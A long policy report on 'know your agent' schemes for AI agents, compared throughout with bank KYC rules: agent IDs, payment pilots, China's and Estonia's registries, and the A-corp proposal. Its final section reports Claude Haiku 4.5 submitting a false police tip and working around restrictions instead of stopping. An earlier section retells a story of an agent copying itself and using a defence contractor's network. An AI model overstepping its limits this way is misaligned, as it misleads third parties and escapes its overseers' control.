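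Commerce has since dealt with part of the problem through export controls. It had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that these controls did not cover providing cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exception. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

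Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. The rule also makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting up data centres, because those networked to work as a unit are counted together, much as a bank must add up one customer's cash deposits at different branches. But the rule depends on where a customer is based and creates no general duty to verify who rents computing power, so it does little about a rogue agent or an American scammer.

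### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's important actions, such as a purchase or a request to a bank. The identifier could link to an "agent card" describing the underlying AI system, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. If victims reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on its transactions to find its card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

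Banks and other services could encourage deployers to adopt identifiers by refusing agents without one from a trusted deployer. An agent might get around this by using a service's ordinary website and pretending to be human. *Visibility into AI Agents* therefore suggests that services could require proof of human identity for high-risk actions, and cites KYC and Egan and Heim's paper as precedents. It takes only this general idea from banking, not the rules on ownership or suspicious activity. Chan and his co-authors warned that agents might generate fake identity documents or steal real ones. Even genuine proof shows only that a real person exists, and that person may have passed the check and then handed the work to an agent.

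The paper gives another financial precedent that may be more useful. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, collects the identities of large traders so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers, whereas a bank cannot see that a customer has spread $45,000 in cash across five banks. A regulator with similar information about agents could notice that one person was running hundreds of apparently separate ones.

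If many services refused unidentified agents, users would have to rely on approved deployers, which might log far too much of the users' activity. Chan and colleagues suggested starting with voluntary standards and limiting any requirement to high-risk services. They also wanted free tools to help people who run their own agents obtain identifiers.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further by proposing an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. Two customers of the same company therefore have agents with different IDs. If an attacker hijacks one agent, a shop can block it and still serve the other. The deployer can sign the ID digitally, which makes it hard to forge.

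An AI system's ID need not name the user. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that a basic ID include a description of the system, a record of past incidents and links to the IDs of related agents. If a deployer had verified the user through KYC, it could attach that information in a form that only government authorities could see. A shop could then report an agent without learning who its user was. Chan and his co-authors call this selective disclosure, and caution that anyone who obtained the information could still pass it on.

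They recommended only limited trials of agent IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. A payment service might limit how often agents without IDs could use it, but should still give them access. Such a limit is milder than the outright refusals suggested in *Visibility into AI Agents*, and it protects people who run their own agents and can't easily get an ID.

### Tracing a scam call

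*IDs for AI Systems* includes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to carry out phone scams. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, and each calls victims through a telephone company. With IDs, the investigation would go as follows:

1. Each sub-agent gives the telephone company its ID, which contains information about its deployer and a link to the original agent's ID.
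2. The company stores the ID with its record of the call.
3. Some victims complain to the company, which alerts the police.
4. The police use the call records and IDs to find the sub-agents' deployers, and may get a warrant to see the deployers' logs.
5. The police and the deployers follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

Without the links, the police might shut down one sub-agent after another and never reach the person who started them all. But Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the police could also ask internet providers to trace the agents' IP addresses, so IDs might only speed up an investigation that was already possible.

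The scammer could also choose deployers that do not use IDs, or run the agents without a deployer. The telephone company could require an ID before giving an agent a line, but that would conflict with the paper's recommendation that agents without IDs keep access to services. An exception for telephone lines might be sensible, given how much harm a scam caller can do.

The links lead to an account, so the last step of the investigation depends on how well the deployer knows its user. The police probably have a name if the deployer checked a passport when the user opened the account, but if it accepted an email address and a stolen credit card, they may find only the cardholder, who is another victim. Bank-style KYC would be most useful at this step, but an agent's ID cannot provide it.

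### Binding an agent to a legal identity

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes what is needed as identity binding, which means authenticating the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. A passport check alone shows who a customer is but not which agent is theirs, and linking an agent to an identity nobody has checked may lead to a false name.

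*Infrastructure for AI Agents* treats bank KYC as an existing source of verified identities rather than as rules to copy. Banks already authenticate their customers under KYC rules, so if an agent pays a bill from its user's bank account, the bank knows whose account it is. But some services know their users only by a pseudonym, and no comparable system exists for agents that deal directly with one another or for other parties that may share responsibility for an agent, such as an insurer.

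Linking the identity to the agent is also difficult. A deployer could put it in the metadata of whatever the agent produces, but others could read the user's name there or remove the metadata. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could instead hold the identity and reveal it when necessary, much as internet providers share customer information in criminal investigations. They do not specify who could ask for the name or on what grounds, which would largely determine how much privacy users had. American banks do not publish their customers' names either, but since *United States v. Miller* the Constitution has not required the government to get a warrant for bank records.

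Hackers could steal the identities from the intermediary, and fear of exposure could change how people behave. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. The case for it is much stronger when an agent moves large sums of money than when it helps an employee contact a journalist.

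### Three separate checks

"Verifying an agent" can mean any of three checks. Suppose Maria asks a travel company's agent to book a flight for up to $500, and the agent contacts an airline.

- **A provider verifies its user.** The travel company checks that Maria is who she claims to be. Banks do this under KYC, and Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to do it for their largest customers.
- **A service verifies an agent's deployer.** The airline checks that the agent really comes from the travel company, for instance by examining the digital signature on its agent ID.
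- **A service verifies the agent's authority to act.** The airline checks that Maria has allowed this agent to buy this ticket at this price.

An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another. If an attacker hijacks the agent and orders a $3,000 ticket, the travel company still knows who Maria is and the airline has still identified the right deployer, but Maria never authorised the purchase. If a thief opened the travel account in Maria's name, the airline may see a genuine deployer and a valid instruction from the account holder, but the account holder is the thief. If Maria runs the agent herself, the airline has no separate deployer to verify.

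KYC is least helpful in establishing authority, because knowing who a customer is does not show what they have allowed an agent to do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that the user, the deployer or an outside auditor could issue certificates stating how much autonomy an agent has. These certificates would be only as reliable as their issuer. The paper gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

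## Agent identification in 2026 and how well the banking comparison holds

By early December 2026, payment companies were testing ways to identify agents, China had built a national system for doing so, and Estonia's cabinet had approved a bill. None of these schemes legally requires an agent to identify itself or a business to ask who runs the agent.

### Payment pilots

"Know your agent" is the payment industry's name for the checks a bank, merchant or service makes on who runs an agent and what the agent is authorised to do. The industry has a commercial reason to want these checks. Its fraud systems look for signs of automation, such as a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server with no trace of a person using the website, and a legitimate agent restocking a shop overnight shows the same signs as a thief's software.

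Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026) describes two pilots that try to tell them apart. The card network Visa runs the first with the payment software companies BILL and Billtrust, and in it agents pay invoices that the buyer has approved. Billtrust uses a Visa protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment.

The second pilot also includes a check of the agent's authority. Hyundai Card, a credit card company, had an agent manage the euros in an account with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and request currency trades when it needed them. Hyundai Card used a digitally signed mandate to set out what the agent could do. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared each request with the mandate. Kinexys's own agent could then make the trade, pass the request to a human or refuse it.

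Kinexys and Hyundai Card have completed only the first phase, in which one agent dealt with another. This is an easy case because the bank already knew its customer, and the customer had told the bank what to expect. A shop that receives an order from an unknown company's agent has much less information to rely on.

Shops may eventually get help from the card networks. In September 2026 Ant International, a payments company in China's Ant Group, began working with Mastercard and Visa on a common way to recognise trusted agents, according to Gordon's *‘Know your agent’* (2026). Zhuoqun Bian, who runs another Ant company, compared the task with KYC and said financial institutions would have to ask about an agent, "Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" KYC rules help establish who owns an agent but do little to show who authorised it.

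UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, has asked the government for clearer rules on digital verification because agents raise new questions about authorisation, delegation and liability, according to Liang's *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* (2026). For example, identifying an agent correctly doesn't settle who bears the loss if it buys the wrong thing.

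Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 included traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Each agent would have a unique identifier that others can verify. Its credentials would expire and cover only certain actions, and it could not pass them on. This would let people check whom they are dealing with, trace an action afterwards and intervene when an agent malfunctions. Following the principle is voluntary.

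### National systems in China and Estonia

China's system lets an agent prove that a verified person stands behind it without revealing who that person is. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe how it works:

1. A person proves their identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body.
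2. The person registers each of their agents with the Center, which issues the agent a digital credential.
3. When the agent contacts a service that requires identification, it presents fresh proof that it holds a valid credential. The service keeps a record of this.
4. If the agent is later involved in a crime, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match it to a name.

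The ministry knows who the person is but not which agents are theirs, and the Center knows about the agents without learning who owns them. A shop that deals with an agent never learns the owner's name, so it cannot sell or leak that name. An American bank, by contrast, keeps its customers' names and transactions together.

The authors include people from the organisations that built and run the system, so they know its design well but are not independent judges of it. They openly acknowledge its weaknesses. Both bodies belong to the same state, and nothing technical prevents the authorities from compelling both. Nobody has to tell a person that the authorities have traced them. A fraud victim cannot find out who owns an agent without persuading the authorities to trace it.

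Registration is voluntary, and services may accept agents without credentials. He and colleagues wrote before the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so they had no evidence on how many people would register or how often the authorities would trace them.

Estonia's original plan was more about limiting what agents can do. In June 2026 the prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed official "AI ID codes" for agents acting for people, companies and other organisations. An owner might let an agent only view data, or let it draw up payments within a financial limit, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Ilves (2026) explained in a personal essay, *Built for Delegation*, that the plan would only extend Estonia's existing system for delegating authority, although some headlines suggested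 that agents would get legal rights.

By October the draft had been narrowed to let only individuals register an agent at first, and only one each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). A shared register would let the authorities look up the person behind an agent's code. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. One of its managers argued that an agent also needs authentication and signatures about as strong as those of a national identity card, because otherwise people might give broad powers to agents that are easier to hijack than their own accounts.

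No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline for comments. The cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026). The bill still needs parliament's approval.

### A proposal for compulsory checks

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a much stricter system. Agents that take significant actions in public would have to act through an "A-corp", a company owned by people but run by AI systems. A national registry would list each A-corp's owners, its agents' cryptographic keys and the limits on each agent's authority. If an agent with a $10,000 limit tried to order $12,000 of stock, the supplier's computer would check the registry and reject the order within a fraction of a second.

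Businesses would have to check these credentials, much as banks must check their customers' identities. A supplier would normally see only which A-corp it was dealing with, but investigators could get the owners' names. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, in which the shop checks the card and only the bank needs to know who the cardholder is.

They doubt that voluntary checks would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials. Some agents will present false ones, and money launderers prefer partners who ask no questions. Even an honest business may skip the checks to save money and avoid learning something inconvenient. The proposal therefore includes penalties for false credentials and could make businesses that fail to check jointly liable for the harm. A milder version would apply only to high-risk fields, such as finance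 and healthcare.

### Anyone can run an agent

Banks need a licence, so the government knows which institutions to inspect and can fine those that break the rules. Nobody needs a licence to run an agent. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without a deployer checking their identity. A developer can train such a model to identify itself, but users can remove that training.

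However, services can demand identification when an agent tries to use them. An airline can refuse to sell a ticket to an unidentified agent, wherever the agent runs. This works best for payments, because the money usually comes from an account whose owner a bank has already verified. It does not help victims who never deal with the agent, such as the subject of a fake video that someone used an agent to publish.

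Under the A-corp proposal, people shopping for themselves would face no new checks, so an agent without credentials could claim to be a person. Criminal penalties might discourage this, but the police would first have to find whoever ran the agent, which is the problem the credentials are meant to solve. A service can prevent this only by checking humans too, which may be reasonable for opening a bank account or renting a phone line but is excessive for reading a news site.

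### Copies and sub-agents

A bank account keeps its number for years, and every payment leaves a record under it. Agents are much less stable. In the story that opens *How to Count AIs*, someone asks an agent to speed up their home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI visits because one of them used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network.

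An identification scheme can partly avoid this problem by tracking the owner, who stays the same however many agents there are. In the Chinese system, one person can register many agents under the same verified identity. Sub-agents that use their parent's connection to the system also share its cryptographic key, so their signatures all look the same. Knowing the owner may be enough for a court that wants to establish whose agents they were. But an engineer looking for a faulty sub-agent would need to tell them apart, as would a shop that wanted to block one without blocking the others.

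Giving every sub-agent its own key would solve this within one owner's group but require more registrations. When agents with different owners work together, investigators would also need records of which agent instructed which, like the linked agent IDs in the earlier scam-call example. Banks face a similar problem when money passes through a chain of companies, but setting up a company takes far more effort than copying an agent.

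Arbel and colleagues also doubt that holding owners responsible is enough, because even a careful owner cannot foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes. They want A-corps to hold money and property that courts can seize, so that the AI systems running them have a reason to obey the law. This proposal goes well beyond KYC and assumes that AI systems will protect a company's assets in roughly the way human managers do. That may be true, but a registry tracing agents to their owners would be useful either way.

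### Staying within authority

Banks use mandates and spending limits, rather than KYC, to control what someone may do with an account. The Kinexys pilot checks requests against a signed mandate, and the A-corp registry would let businesses see the limits of each agent they deal with.

These limits work well for anything a computer can check against a number or a list. Suppose a restaurant allows its agent to spend up to $10,000 on kitchen equipment. The supplier's system can reject an order for $15,000, or for a car. But if a dishonest seller tricks the agent into paying $9,000 for a worthless oven, the order is within the agent's formal authority and passes every check, even though the restaurant would never have approved it.

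A tighter mandate would prevent more of these mistakes but make the agent less useful. If the restaurant has to specify the model of oven, the seller and the price, it has done most of the shopping itself. A sensible compromise is to let the agent make small purchases alone and ask a human about large or unusual ones, as the Kinexys system can. The owner then has to read each request instead of approving it out of habit.

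### Borrowed names

Criminals can hide behind someone else's name, as launderers did at TD Bank. He and colleagues expect the same with agents, because every real-name registration system has created a black market in verified accounts.

The problem could be worse for agents. China checks a person's identity only once and then lets them register any number of agents, so a criminal who buys one person's cooperation could run thousands. Estonia's limit of one agent per person would prevent that, but it would also stop an honest person from using one agent for taxes and another for shopping.

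A registry could watch for unusual behaviour after registration, as banks do with accounts. If someone who has had two agents for a year registers 500 in a week, the registry could pause the new ones and ask for another face check. Criminals would respond by registering their agents under more people's names, as they do with bank deposits, but each additional person would cost them money and might talk to the police.

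American law enforcement agencies have argued that even a borrowed name gives investigators somewhere to start when they are looking for a company's owner. But the person whose name was borrowed may know little about who recruited them. An A-corp's registered owner could also be a front. Arbel and colleagues cite the federal law requiring companies to report their owners as a precedent, but FinCEN has since exempted almost every company the law covered.

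### Penalties

The Bank of Boston case suggests that a duty to check agents would achieve little unless businesses expected someone to enforce it. The Chinese system does not require services to ask for credentials, and companies in the payment pilots take part by choice.

Payment companies can enforce some rules without the government. A card network can refuse a payment or expel a merchant, and a company that has to cover fraud losses has a good reason to check who is paying. UK Finance's question about liability is important because a bank has much more reason to check an agent's mandate carefully if the bank, rather than the customer, bears the loss when the agent exceeds it.

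Companies have less incentive to identify their customers when the loss falls on someone else. A telephone company, for example, earns money from a scammer's calls, while the victims lose money. Identification will therefore probably spread faster in payments than in telephone or publishing services, where a legal duty to identify customers may do more good.

### Who could be shut out

Strict penalties could also lead to de-risking of agents. If a shop might have to pay for harm done by an agent it failed to check properly, it may accept agents only from a few large deployers. It would then turn away a student who built their own agent, because one small order is not worth the risk.

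A good identification scheme could instead help small operators. In the Chinese system, people run agents on their own devices or cloud accounts and get credentials directly from a public body, so they do not need a large company to vouch for them. A recognised credential might also get the student's agent past fraud filters that now block it for looking automated. This would work only if shops accepted the public credential on the same terms as credentials from the big payment networks.

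Anonymity is harder to protect. The Chinese credential hides a person's name from shops, but the State Information Center can see which agents belong to the same person. Services can also compare their records of a particular agent, and if it books a family's dental and school appointments, those records soon identify the family. Government agencies can ask the Center to block all of a person's agents at once. The rules for appeals are not settled, according to He and colleagues.

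These weaknesses strengthen the case for requiring identification only for actions that could do serious harm, and not for ordinary browsing or messaging. Criminals would benefit from this exemption too, but a compulsory identity check on every message would put far more honest people at risk.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and other unintended actions on real websites. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal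 evaluations.

We can only infer what an agent ID would have changed. If the agent had sent one and the website had stored it, the police could have seen immediately that the tip came from software run by Anthropic and called the company, instead of waiting for it to discover the problem. That might have cut the delay from two months to a few days, provided someone looked at the ID on a message marked as spam.

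The ID would not have made the tip true or stopped the agent from sending it. The website could have rejected tips from agents, but that works only if agents identify themselves as agents. Anthropic found that in most of the incidents Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so Claude might have filled in the form as if it were a person. The police could prevent this by making everyone prove their identity, but some witnesses to a murder will speak only if they can remain anonymous.

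Bank-style customer checks would have made no difference, because Anthropic was running the model itself and had no outside customer to identify. Anthropic needed to notice sooner what its own agent was doing.
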